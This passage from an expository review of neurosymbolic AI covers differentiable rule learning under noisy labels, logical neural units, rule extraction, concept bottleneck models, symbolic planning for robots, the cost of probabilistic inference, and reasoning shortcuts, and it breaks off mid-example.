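Suppose someone mislabels 6 as not even. The rules above now fail the test because they imply that 6 is even, although they agree with ten of the eleven labels. The learner either finds a convoluted program that makes an exception for 6 or, if its language is too limited for that, finds nothing. If the data contain the same case twice with different labels, no rules in any language can fit both labels.

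*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) replaces the strict test with a loss to minimise. Its system, ∂ILP, still looks for rules like the ones above, but a wrong label only increases the correct rules' loss instead of disqualifying them.

### Giving every candidate rule a weight

A ∂ILP user first writes a template for each rule. The template fixes how many extra variables the rule may contain and whether its conditions may use relations that ∂ILP is still learning. ∂ILP then generates every rule that fits the template.

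In one of their examples, the facts are $p(a,b)$, $p(b,c)$ and $p(c,d)$, which we can think of as one-way roads between four towns. The task is to learn $q(X,Y)$, which is true if a driver can get from $X$ to $Y$. The first template produces 8 candidate rules and the second produces 58. Since ∂ILP defines every relation by exactly two rules, there are 8 × 58 = 464 possible definitions. The right one is:

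$$q(X,Y)\leftarrow p(X,Y)\qquad\qquad q(X,Y)\leftarrow p(X,Z)\wedge q(Z,Y)$$

Each definition $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the system converts the weights into probabilities $e^{w_i}/\sum_j e^{w_j}$. Every statement, such as $q(a,c)$, has a value between 0 and 1. The system repeats the following steps a fixed number of times:

1. Work out what each definition would conclude from the current values. The value of a conclusion is the product of the values of its conditions, and if there are several ways to reach it, the highest product counts.
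2. Average these conclusions over all the definitions, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Combine the average $y$ with the statement's old value $x$ to get $x+y-xy$.

Suppose the right definition has a probability of 0.7, and a definition that covers only direct roads has the other 0.3. After the first round, all direct connections have the value 1. In the second round, only the right definition connects $a$ to $c$ through $b$, so $q(a,c)$ is 0.7. In the third, $q(a,d)$ is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The correct label is 1, so the loss is −ln 0.49, or 0.71. If the right definition had a probability of 0.8, the loss would be only 0.45, so gradient descent increases the right definition's weight.

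After 6,000 training steps, Evans and Grefenstette kept every rule with a probability above 0.1 and discarded the weights. When training on error-free data succeeded, all the probability had moved to a single definition, so discarding the weights changed nothing.

### Training on flipped labels

Evans and Grefenstette then flipped a share of the labels at random before training and kept the same wrong labels throughout. The table gives the mean squared error on new, correctly labelled examples. A system that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

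| Labels flipped | Predecessor | Less than | Member of a list | Son | Connected | Undirected edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.425 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.032 |

The hybrid's error increases gradually as more labels are wrong, whereas a classical learner can fail after a single wrong label. Evans and Grefenstette say that performance is reasonable with up to 20% of labels wrong. That is a fair description of three or four of the tasks, but it overstates the results on "son" and "predecessor".

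∂ILP tolerates errors partly because its rules cannot refer to particular objects. This makes it hard for the system to fit an isolated mistake about the number 6, for example, by writing an exception. The same restriction helps it generalise. After training on the numbers 0 to 6, it found rules for divisibility by three that hold for numbers of any size.

Wrong labels can also make the rules less clear, because the system may divide the probability among several definitions. Flipping half of the labels can reduce clarity more than flipping all of them. With every label flipped in a task of recognising even numbers, the system learns a clear rule for odd numbers.

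Even without wrong labels, success depends on the random initial weights. Over 200 runs per task, ∂ILP always learned "less than", but it learned one version of "even" in 48.5% of runs and divisibility by three in only 10%. Evans and Grefenstette suggest training about 100 times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. With a success rate of 10%, at least one of the 100 runs would almost certainly succeed, but training would take about 100 times as much computation as a single run.

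### The cost of listing every rule

Memory was the main limit on ∂ILP. It stores a value for every possible statement under every possible definition, and the largest part of this storage grows with the cube of the number of objects. By Evans and Grefenstette's formulas, the example with four towns needs about 276,000 numbers, and the same rules with 100 towns would need about 2.8 billion. They therefore allowed relations between at most two objects and did not try the larger standard datasets. Giving each rule its own weight would cut the number of weights from 464 to 66, but that version got stuck on the harder tasks.

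∂ILP solved all 20 small tasks with error-free data, while Metagol, a leading classical system, solved 17 and went into an infinite loop on the other three. But Metagol could solve problems too large for ∂ILP, including one about chess strategy. Gradient descent made rule learning more tolerant of errors but restricted it to smaller problems.

Someone also had to write the templates. This is much less work than writing the rules, but a well-chosen template can reveal part of the answer. Evans and Grefenstette tried searching for templates automatically and found that this took an enormous amount of computation.

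Later systems avoid listing whole rules. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes one, dNL-ILP, that learns rules directly without restrictive templates. *ANDRE* (2026) makes a separate soft choice for each possible condition, whether to include it, include its negation or leave it out. With 20 possible conditions, it weighs 60 options instead of about 3.5 billion combinations. Penalties push these soft choices towards valid rules. The paper reports that the method scales to large knowledge bases and is robust to wrong labels.

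### Neurons that compute AND and OR

Networks of logical units also make a separate choice for each condition. Instead of adding up its weighted inputs, each unit computes a soft AND or a soft OR. In the version by Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, the weight $a_j$ of an AND unit is the probability that input $j$ is necessary, and the weight $o_j$ of an OR unit is the probability that input $j$ is sufficient. If $c_j$ is the value of the input, the basic formulas are

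$$\text{AND}=\prod_j\bigl(1-a_j(1-c_j)\bigr),\qquad \text{OR}=1-\prod_j\bigl(1-o_jc_j\bigr)$$

An AND unit with a weight of 1 for "gram-negative", 1 for "round" and 0 for "rash" has the same conditions as MYCIN's Rule 009. If the weight for "gram-negative" is 0.8 instead, the unit outputs 0.2 rather than 0 for a round, gram-positive organism. Perreault and colleagues also allow negative weights, which mean that an input must be absent, and add a term for relevant facts missing from the data.

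These units are hard to train because they multiply many numbers below 1. If an AND unit has 100 inputs and each contributes a factor of 0.9, the output is about 0.00003. The gradients are similarly small, so training barely changes the weights.

Perreault and colleagues' network recovered the rules of tic-tac-toe exactly from final boards labelled only by whether X had won. An earlier system, the Rule-based Representation Learner, also has AND and OR units, but its last layer adds up their outputs with numerical weights. In the same test, it spread the solution over many units. Readable units therefore don't make a network readable if it combines them in a way that is hard to follow.

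### From soft weights to crisp rules

Training produces weights such as 0.8, but a rule either includes a condition or doesn't. Getting a readable rule therefore requires rounding the weights, which can change the answers.

The soft version of AND is one source of the problem. If two conditions have values of 0.8 and 0.6, multiplying them gives 0.48, which rounds to false. If we round first, both conditions are true, and so is the conjunction. Seven conditions at 0.9 also multiply to about 0.48, so a rule can fail even when every condition is nearly certain.

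*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) avoids this by using Gödel logic, which takes the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR. The minimum of 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.6, which rounds to true. In general, rounding the inputs before applying the formula gives the same result as rounding the output, as long as no input is exactly 0.5.

The language LoH adds a choice operator to ordinary logic. For example, $[a,b]\wedge[c,d]$ stands for four formulas, from $a\wedge c$ to $b\wedge d$, and training picks one option in each bracket. The system scores every option, subtracts the average of the bracket's two highest scores from each, so that only the highest stays positive, and then applies $\sigma$. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 become 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, which give weights of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.08. Exactly one weight in each bracket is always above one half. Choosing those options gives a crisp formula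 at every point in training, and this formula always makes the same decisions as the soft model.

However, Gödel logic is harder to train because the minimum depends on only one input at a time, so the others receive no gradient. When Evans and Grefenstette tried it in ∂ILP, the success rate on one task fell from 100% to 44%, and they chose multiplication instead. Bizzaro and Daniele add random noise to the scores during training, which helps the system escape poor solutions.

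They tested this on a harder version of tic-tac-toe in which each cell is a handwritten digit: 0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for blank. The only label is whether X has won, so a network has to learn to read the digits while the logical part learns the rules. After training, they checked which digit each output responded to and named the output accordingly. Bizzaro (2026) reports F1 scores over 30 runs, where 1 is perfect and always predicting the more common outcome gets 0.39.

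| Model | Soft model on images | Crisp formula on the true symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.91 | none |
| Differentiable logic network | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| MLLP, OR of ANDs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MLLP, AND of ORs | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoH, OR of ANDs | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| LoH, AND of ORs | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The two columns differ in two ways, because the crisp formulas are rounded and also receive the correct symbols instead of the network's reading of the images. Rounding does not change LoH's decisions, so LoH's gain presumably comes from removing digit-recognition errors. MLLP is a network of AND and OR units that uses multiplication. When its inputs still come from its own reading of the images, rounding lowers its scores from 0.80 to 0.76 and from 0.94 to 0.92.

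The differentiable logic network's formula does no better than a guess that ignores the board. Each unit in the network takes two inputs and learns which of the 16 possible logical operations to perform. During training, a unit can be a blend, such as 55% AND and 45% OR. For the inputs 1 and 0, this blend gives 0.45, but the formula keeps only the AND, which gives 0. Later units were trained on the blended values, so these errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

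LoH found the textbook formula, with its eight winning lines, in only 4 of the 30 runs. The other formulas were usually almost right, but they could mislead a reader who took them for the rules of the game.

The choice operator is also useful when experts know part of the answer. In a test on simulated wildfires, Bizzaro and Daniele mixed three correct rules with 12 plausible but wrong ones, and LoH had to choose among the 32,768 possible subsets. It did better than ∂ILP when there were rules to learn, and its lead was larger when there were more possibilities. But they had to modify ∂ILP considerably for this comparison, so the result may partly reflect those changes.

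### Rules from a finished network

Another approach, used in 79 of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, is to train an ordinary network and extract rules from it afterwards. By their definition, extraction leaves the network unchanged and produces rules, a tree or another symbolic model that approximates its behaviour. The simplest method is to run the network on many inputs, record its outputs and fit a decision tree to them. This can help when labels are noisy, because the network may already have averaged out some of the labelling errors.

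The standard measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the extracted rules $s$ and the network $f$ give the same answer:

$$\text{fidelity}=P\bigl(s(x)=f(x)\bigr)$$

Fidelity measures how often the extracted rules agree with the network, while accuracy measures how often they are right. With two possible answers, if the network is right on 90% of cases and the rules agree with it on 95%, the rules could be right on 85% to 95%. Like other post-hoc explanations, rules with high fidelity may still be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect how the network reaches its answers.

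Stan and colleagues report a conflict between fidelity and simplicity. Compact rule sets miss edge cases, and larger ones become unreadable. For example, suppose that a network raises an alarm when two measurements, each between 0 and 1, add up to more than 1, and that patients are spread evenly over this range. Each extracted rule covers one interval of the first measurement, such as "if the first is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second is above 0.5, raise the alarm". The rules form a staircase along the network's diagonal boundary. With $k$ equal steps, they disagree with the network on a share $1/(4k)$ of patients:

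| Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 25 | 99% |
| 250 | 99.9% |

The rules and the model disagree only near the decision boundary. A rule set with 95% fidelity could therefore give a doctor a wrong explanation for a borderline patient, and borderline patients are probably the ones for whom an explanation matters most. With more measurements, the number of rules grows much faster. As with parity, the difficulty depends on the rule language, since a single rule would be enough if rules could add numbers.

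Extracted trees have the same problem. Stan and colleagues find that trees may have to grow deep to match a network, and that small changes in the data or the thresholds can produce a different tree. If the kind of input changes after deployment, someone may have to extract the rules again. The conflict is less severe in some studies in the review, which report high fidelity even after pruning the rules.

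LoH's crisp formula doesn't have this problem because it can replace the soft model without changing any decision. If the formula is too simple for an edge case, the system makes a mistake that a test on labelled data can reveal. With extracted rules, the network still makes the decision, and the user may get a reason that doesn't apply.

### The size of the problems

The best evidence on real data comes from Bizzaro and Daniele's comparison of LoH with other models on 12 standard tables. LoH averaged an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.89 for neural networks, 0.86 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.82 for decision trees. On nine of the tables, LoH matched or beat the neural network, or trailed it by at most 0.02. One of the nine is a census table for predicting whether a person has a high income, which no rule could predict perfectly from the available columns. Both models scored 0.81 on it, as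 we would expect from Rudin's argument about noisy outcomes.

On the other three tables, LoH was 0.13 to 0.16 behind. Bizzaro and Daniele suspect that it handles large numbers of classes badly, since one of these tables has 18 classes and another has 26. This is plausible for the 18-class table, which covers chess endings, because an ordinary decision tree scored 0.81 there against LoH's 0.69. But the third table, on Connect Four, has only three classes. All the models that give readable rules scored 0.58 or 0.59 on it, while the neural network and gradient-boosted trees reached 0.71. Short rules may be a poor way to describe who is winning on a board with 42 cells.

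LoH's formulas were fairly short. A version restricted to an OR of ANDs used about 17 rules with three or four conditions each for the census table, and about 14 rules with five conditions each for a bank marketing table. The crisp version of MLLP used 119 rules for the bank table, more than most people would want to read. For tic-tac-toe, however, MLLP found the minimum of eight rules, and LoH used 12 on average.

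Thoma and colleagues' system learns rules without computing gradients for them. It starts with no rules and evolves them over up to 500 generations. In each generation, it tries several new rules, trains a network for each variant and keeps one of the best. It had to discover 30 hidden sets of rules about eight yes-no concepts, each shown as a handwritten digit. Over 150 runs, its median accuracy approached 99%, about the same as a plain network's. But eight yes-no concepts allow only 256 combinations, and the 20,000 training examples would cover each one many times. The labels were also all correct, both here and in the tic-tac-toe test, so these experiments show that the systems can cope with varied handwriting but don't test whether they can cope with wrong labels.

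Performance is much worse when the readable part has to work on pixels directly. In *Taxonomic Networks*, Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) used either a symbolic method or gradient descent to train trees that sort images into increasingly specific categories. With both methods, accuracy was about 96% on handwritten digits and 84% to 87% on small pictures of clothing. Accuracy was only 34% and 38% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles on which ordinary deep networks reach well over 90%.

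## Are hybrids as accurate as neural networks, and what do they cost?

The trees that Wang and colleagues trained on raw pixels did badly on photographs. Most hybrids avoid this by giving the pixels to a deep network and applying rules only to its output. These hybrids can compete with purely neural systems, but their results differ a lot between tasks. Mättas and colleagues note that the field has no generally accepted measure of progress, so they limit each comparison in their survey to a particular task, dataset and measure.

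### Questions about pictures and videos

For several years, hybrids and neural networks were compared mainly on CLEVR, a 2017 benchmark of questions about computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A typical question asks how many metal objects are to the left of the small red cube. To answer it, a system has to find the cube, find everything to its left, pick out the metal objects and count them. In 2018, a hybrid called NS-VQA answered 99.8% of the questions correctly. One network turned the image into a table of objects, another translated the question into a short program, and an ordinary interpreter ran the program on the table. Purely neural systems did nearly as well. MAC scored 98.9% the same year, and MDETR reached 99.7% in 2021.

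CLEVRER (2020) tests models with questions about short videos of colliding objects. Predictive questions ask what will happen next, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if one object had been missing. NS-DR, the hybrid introduced with CLEVRER, added a learned simulator of the objects' motion to the earlier design. Each question has several options, and NS-DR judged all of them correctly for 68.7% of the predictive questions but only 42.2% of the counterfactual ones. It judged 74.1% of individual counterfactual options correctly, and at that rate three independent judgements would all be right 41% of the time. Later that year, researchers at DeepMind published Aloe, a transformer that works on learned features of objects and has no program or interpreter. Aloe scored 87.5% on the predictive questions and 75.6% on the counterfactual ones, and it needed less than 60% of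 the labelled data to overtake NS-DR.

NS-DR's interpreter ran each program on what the other parts supplied, so it was not the weak point. But the simulator had to predict paths that the video did not show. A small error in a path can change whether it predicts a collision, and the system had no rule that could correct such an error.

These benchmarks also favour hybrids, because a few shapes, colours and materials describe everything in the scene. Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025), in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, point out that the object attributes symbolic methods need are often hard to extract from pixels. They also warn that conclusions from question-answering benchmarks may not carry over to robots or open-ended video.

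### Few examples and longer problems

Explicit structure should help most when data are scarce, because the network has less to learn, and on CLEVR it did. With a tenth of the training data, NS-CL, a hybrid from 2019, scored 98.9%, while MAC's score fell to 67.3%. The hybrid needed examples to learn what "red" and "cube" look like, but not how to filter or count. Aloe's result on CLEVRER shows that a network with a suitable design can also learn from little data.

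The symbolic method of Wang and colleagues builds its trees by storing an average and a variance for each category and updating them after every image. It needs less data and computation than gradient descent, but gradient descent finds more accurate trees when it has enough of both. Wang and colleagues compare this tradeoff with an older result about two simple classifiers. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the inputs are independent within each class, approaches its best accuracy with fewer examples than logistic regression does, but its best accuracy is lower if the assumption is wrong. Built-in structure reduces the estimation error, but wrong structure adds an approximation error that more data cannot remove.

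Explicit rules have a clearer advantage when problems get longer. The rule for adding numbers column by column is the same for any number of columns. Marra and colleagues report that training neural and symbolic parts together improved on neural baselines when test problems were longer than those used in training. The problems were multi-digit addition and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

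The rule is correct for numbers of any length, but the answers get less accurate as the numbers get longer because there are more digits for the network to misread. If the network reads 99% of digits correctly, it will read both numbers correctly 98% of the time when they have one digit each, 92% when they have four, and 74% when they have 15.

Neural systems can learn to handle large problems too. In one test in *Planning with Transformers* (2026), transformers trained on 30 or more examples solved every planning problem at sizes 22 and 39. Those trained on ten examples solved 92% at size 22 and none at size 39, and those trained on five solved 82% and 6%. The transformers apparently needed more than ten examples to learn something that works like a general rule.

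### Robots that plan with symbols

In planning, hybrids do well even against recent neural models. The hybrid's symbolic planner needs a list of possible actions with the conditions and effects of each, usually in a language called PDDL. For a robot that stacks blocks, one entry might allow it to pick up a block only if its gripper is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The planner then searches for a sequence of permitted actions that reaches the goal. The neural network only has to describe the situation the camera shows.

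*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) explores its surroundings and writes a symbolic description of them. A tree search then compares possible plans, using only actions whose conditions are met. Open models with 4 to 27 billion weights did substantially better in this system than larger models that chose actions directly from images. They also generated fewer tokens and processed fewer images. Smaller models that generate less text should use less energy, although the search adds some computation.

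*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports a similar result for block stacking and the Tower of Hanoi. Symbolic search did much better in every domain than having a vision-language model plan directly. But in one part of the evaluation, the model is given a correct list of actions and has to describe only the starting situation and the goal. The result is good evidence for symbolic search with correct rules, but it doesn't show how well the system would do if someone had to work out the rules for an unfamiliar setting, such as a new kitchen.

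A vision-language-action model outputs a robot's movements directly. *NS-VLA* (2026) adds a symbolic plan to such a model. The system splits an instruction into steps, such as picking up an object and then placing it, and moves on only when the conditions for the next step hold. In a test on a real robot arm, each system made 100 attempts, ten at each of ten tasks. NS-VLA succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for VLA-Adapter, a purely neural model. The margin of error on this 20-point gain is about 14 points. The gain is probably real, but ten picking, moving and placing tasks are too few to tell how large it would be elsewhere.

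### The price of a concept bottleneck on real images

A list of actions can include everything that matters for stacking blocks, but listing everything that matters in a photograph is much harder. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that a concept bottleneck model may lose accuracy when the answer depends strongly on concepts outside its vocabulary. If two species of bird differ only in their tails and no concept describes tails, the model cannot tell them apart, however good its network is.

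De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, try to avoid this by taking the vocabulary from a network that already does the task well. Their method has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, splits the first network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image.
2. GPT-4.1 looks at images that activate a feature and images that don't, and gives the feature a name.
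3. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not.
4. A new layer learns to predict the named concepts, and a linear model computes the answer from them.

They also limit the number of concepts behind each answer. This is the fewest concepts whose contributions make up at least 95% of the total, where a concept's contribution is the size of its score times its weight. If the contributions are 3.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total is 5.0. The two largest make up 90% of it and the three largest make up 98%, so the count is three.

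The table gives the accuracy of the original network and of the bottlenecks. The last column averages six models that use between 5 and 30 concepts per answer.

| Task | Original network | Best earlier bottleneck, 5 concepts | De Santis and colleagues, 5 concepts | De Santis and colleagues, 5 to 30 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species of bird | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
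| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

With five concepts, the new method is 3 points less accurate than the original networks on birds, 4 points less on ImageNet and almost 7 points less on skin lesions. The loss is smaller with more concepts. De Santis concedes in MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) that black-box models still do better. The comparison may also understate the loss, because the original networks are old designs and the best current models score around 90% on ImageNet.

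Limiting the number of concepts per answer keeps explanations short and makes the accuracy comparison with the original network fairer. Without it, a linear model may be able to ignore what the concepts mean. Suppose the original network describes an image by a list $a$ of $n$ features, and the bottleneck computes $K$ concept scores as $c=Wa$. If $K$ is at least $n$, then for almost any choice of $W$, a linear model can recover $a$ from $c$. The ImageNet bottleneck has 2,648 concepts and its network has 2,048 features, so this could happen there. De Santis and colleagues found that one earlier method nearly matched the original network on birds with only one or two concepts per answer, even when the concepts were random words. The method had labelled each concept only on images of the species assigned to it, so recognising the concept was almost the same as recognising the species. A bottleneck's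 accuracy is therefore informative only if the same design does much worse with meaningless concepts. Even with the limit, bottlenecks that use random words score well above chance.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also finds that accuracy rises with the number of concepts. Averaged over three image datasets, accuracy almost levelled off at 300 concepts, and 50 gave reasonable results.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, report little or no loss with far fewer concepts than earlier methods that need no human labels. They also start from the features of a sparse autoencoder, but they add them one at a time. In each round, the procedure compares the bottleneck's answers with those of a black-box model built on the same frozen network. It then adds the concept that best explains the remaining difference,

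$$j^\star=\arg\max_j\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}$$

where $c_j$ lists the activations of concept $j$ over all the inputs and $R$ is the part of the black-box model's output that the bottleneck does not yet reproduce. The final training stage repeatedly switches off the end of the list, so that the model learns to answer from the first few concepts alone. It can then stop early on easy inputs and use more concepts on hard ones.

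On six image and two text datasets, these bottlenecks came close to the black-box model's accuracy and sometimes matched or exceeded it. Part of the difference from the previous result may come from the tasks, since four of the image datasets have only 10 to 20 classes. The designs also differ. Stammer and colleagues use the autoencoder's features directly and name them afterwards. De Santis and colleagues regard such a name as only a hypothesis, so they make the bottleneck predict the named concept itself, which is harder and probably lowers accuracy somewhat.

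Another option is to keep using the original network to make decisions. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, which researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed. It translates the reasoning of a car's neural planner into concepts such as "close to cyclist" without changing how well the car drives. CW-Net therefore avoids the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't test whether a car could drive equally well using the concepts alone.

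### Why exact inference is hard

DeepProbLog sums over combinations of concepts, which ordinary networks don't have to do. This can take a lot of computation, because $n$ yes-no concepts have $2^n$ combinations.

There is probably no shortcut that always works. Suppose a program could compute such sums exactly and quickly for any set of rules. Give each concept a probability of one half, so that every combination has the probability $1/2^n$, and ask for the probability that the rules hold. Then

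$$\text{number of combinations that satisfy the rules}=2^n\times P(\text{rules hold})$$

so the program could count the solutions of any logical formula. That is the standard #P-complete problem, and exact inference is therefore #P-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in that class. For example, the rule "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $c$)" holds in four of the eight combinations, so its probability is one half. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. If the rules only require at least one concept in each of many pairs to be true, making every concept true satisfies them, but nobody knows an efficient way to count all the solutions.

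Compiling the rules into a circuit, as ProbLog does, moves most of the work to the beginning. Besides making the alternatives exclude each other, the compiler ensures that the parts of each "and" have no concepts in common. The rule above becomes "$a$ and $c$, or not $a$ and $b$", and its probability is

$$P=p_a\,p_c+(1-p_a)\,p_b$$

With probabilities of 0.9 for $a$, 0.2 for $b$ and 0.7 for $c$, this gives 0.63 + 0.02 = 0.65. The program compiles the rules only once. It can then compute the probability and its gradient as often as training requires, each time in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

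The circuit's size depends on the rules. Two 15-digit numbers involve 30 images and $10^{30}$ combinations of digits, but a program that adds them column by column has to remember only the carry. Each column has 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so 15 columns involve about 3,000 cases. For multiplication, Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that a decision diagram that tests the bits in a fixed order must grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. Marra and colleagues note that this kind of growth can make compilation impossible. Software such as KLay runs circuits faster by rearranging them for graphics processors, but this doesn't help if the circuit is too large to build.

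### What approximation gives away

An engineer can accept an approximate probability instead. In the earlier digit example, the exact probability that two digits add up to 8 was 0.74. Suppose a program looks at the most probable combinations first and stops after two. Reading the images as 3 and 5 has a probability of 0.72 and gives 8, and reading them as 3 and 3 has a probability of 0.18 and gives 6. The remaining 0.10 belongs to combinations the program has not checked, so the probability of 8 lies between 0.72 and 0.82. That may be enough to choose an answer. Marra and colleagues describe methods that provide such guaranteed bounds and tighten them the longer they run. The bounds may stay wide, however, if the probability is spread over many combinations.

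Other methods give up the guarantee. EXAL trains on a sample of the combinations that explain an answer. A-NeSI trains a neural network to imitate the inference, so that later queries are fast. Someone must then check how good the imitation is on each task, and an answer that contradicts the rules may get a probability above zero. A compromise is to approximate only during training. Marra and colleagues mention systems that learn from local calculations that take little compute, but use a discrete solver, Toulbar2, to make the final predictions.

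### Four frameworks on small tasks

Sinha and colleagues measured how much time and memory frameworks for building hybrids use. The frameworks included DeepProbLog, Scallop, DomiKnowS and LEFT, which uses a language model to turn a question about an image into a logical formula. The table gives training time per example in milliseconds, followed by memory in megabytes.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS | LEFT |
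|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 5.8 / 740 | 6.5 / 581 | 37.7 / 574 | not applicable |
| Infer who works where | 20.7 / 3,767 | 1.5 / 297 | 14.9 / 577 | not applicable |
| Infer properties of number lists | 5.5 / 1,588 | 0.9 / 345 | 77.5 / 1,039 | not applicable |
| Answer a question about shapes | 755.1 / 1,346 | 13.2 / 768 | 81.0 / 1,413 | 6.2 / 755 |

The last task is to determine whether a small artificial image contains a red shape above a blue circle. DeepProbLog took 57 times as long as Scallop, which can skip improbable combinations. The rule applies to every ordered pair of objects, so five objects make 20 pairs, and a street scene with 20 objects would make 380, each with its own uncertain colours, shapes and positions.

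Some of the differences in speed have little to do with logic. Sinha and colleagues attribute part of Scallop's speed to its efficient implementation in Rust, and DomiKnowS's slow training to the time spent loading the whole data graph into memory. DeepProbLog trained slightly faster than Scallop on digit addition. The table compares hybrids only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much computation the rules add to running a plain network.

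### Who supplies the knowledge now

MYCIN's rules and Cyc's assertions took years of expert work. Pretrained models can now do much of this work, especially labelling concepts. De Santis and colleagues paid about 14 cents per concept for GPT-4.1's labels and another 2 cents to name the concept. At those prices, the 278 bird concepts cost about $45, the 73 skin lesion concepts $12 and the 2,648 ImageNet concepts $420. The cost stayed low because the autoencoder picked out the images worth labelling. Labelling all 1.3 million ImageNet training images for every concept at the same rate would cost around $480,000.

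Cheap labels from a model such as GPT-4.1 can be wrong. The bottleneck scored an image with a given concept higher than one without it about 90% of the time for birds and about 81% for skin lesions. But GPT-4.1 also supplied the labels for this test, so the figures measure the bottleneck's agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with human experts such as dermatologists.

Vocabularies also take little work to produce, but a language model that proposes concepts without access to the data can include ones that don't apply. The lists for skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report", neither of which is visible in a picture of a mole. Concepts extracted from a trained network avoid this problem but still need reliable names. Stammer and colleagues argue that a person should check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

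Language models can also draft rules. Sinha and colleagues describe a version of DomiKnowS in which the user explains the problem in ordinary language. A language model proposes concepts and relations, the user corrects them over several rounds, and the model translates the user's constraints into logic. Language models can produce false information, so someone still has to check the result. Checking the rules is probably faster than writing them, but it requires much the same expertise.

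The frameworks also need programming work that a plain network doesn't. A DeepProbLog user has to turn the raw data into logical queries by hand. In one task, a DomiKnowS user had to write out every possible query in advance and switch on the relevant ones. Sinha and colleagues think the lack of convenient software discourages developers from using hybrids.

### Where rules help and where they limit the system

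Hybrids are competitive with neural networks when people can state the rules completely and a network can recognise the concepts reliably. Addition, block stacking and the Tower of Hanoi meet both conditions. On these tasks, the rules help most when examples are few or problems are long. In these cases, a hybrid can also take less compute to run than a larger neural model, if its inference stays manageable.

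On photographs, the vocabulary limits a hybrid's accuracy. In the most careful comparison, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points with short explanations, which may be acceptable for sorting birds but is harder to accept for diagnosing skin lesions. On CLEVRER, NS-DR was limited by its simulator, whose mistakes could make an answer wrong even when the program was correct.

The rules can also be wrong or too strict. Marra and colleagues warn that such constraints can make a system worse or force its solutions away from the data. For example, if a robot's list of actions allows it to put objects only on empty surfaces, it will never stack two boxes, however many demonstrations it sees. A robot controlled only by a neural network could learn to stack them from the same demonstrations.

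## Do the symbols in a hybrid mean what their names say?

Accuracy comparisons mostly score final answers, but a hybrid's trace also lists the concepts behind each answer. A user who reads "red light" in the trace will assume that the camera image contained one. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that this assumption is correct. A network that learns its concepts only from the answers can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and still get every answer right, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

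### Stopping for the wrong reason

The usual example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its network can learn to output "red light" whenever either one is present and never output "pedestrian". The rule still gives the right decision for every image, so the training loss is already minimal and more images of the same kind will not correct the network. When someone crosses a street that has no traffic lights, the car stops, and the trace gives a red light as the reason. This explanation is faithful to the computation, because the rule did receive "red light" and conclude "stop", but it is false because there was no red light on the street.

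The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with other rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting it in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. When a pedestrian is there, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on. They also point out that the shortcut does no harm if the rules stay the same and only the decisions matter.

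Shortcuts are easy to find because the rule is permissive. A street can have a red light, a pedestrian, both, or neither, and the car must stop in the first three situations. A network that processes the whole image can label each of these three as any of the three without changing a decision. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groundings that fit even a complete dataset, and 26 of them are wrong. If the network must also recognise green lights, and the car may go only on green with no red light and no pedestrian, the car must stop in seven of the eight situations and the number of groundings rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

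### Six ways to read four sums

A smaller version of digit addition makes it possible to list all the shortcuts. The training data contain only the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Each number on the left is a handwritten image, and one network reads every image separately and may output any digit from 0 to 9. If $a_n$ is the digit that the network outputs for images of $n$, the data require

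$$a_0+a_0=0,\qquad a_0+a_1=1,\qquad a_2+a_3=5,\qquad a_2+a_4=6$$

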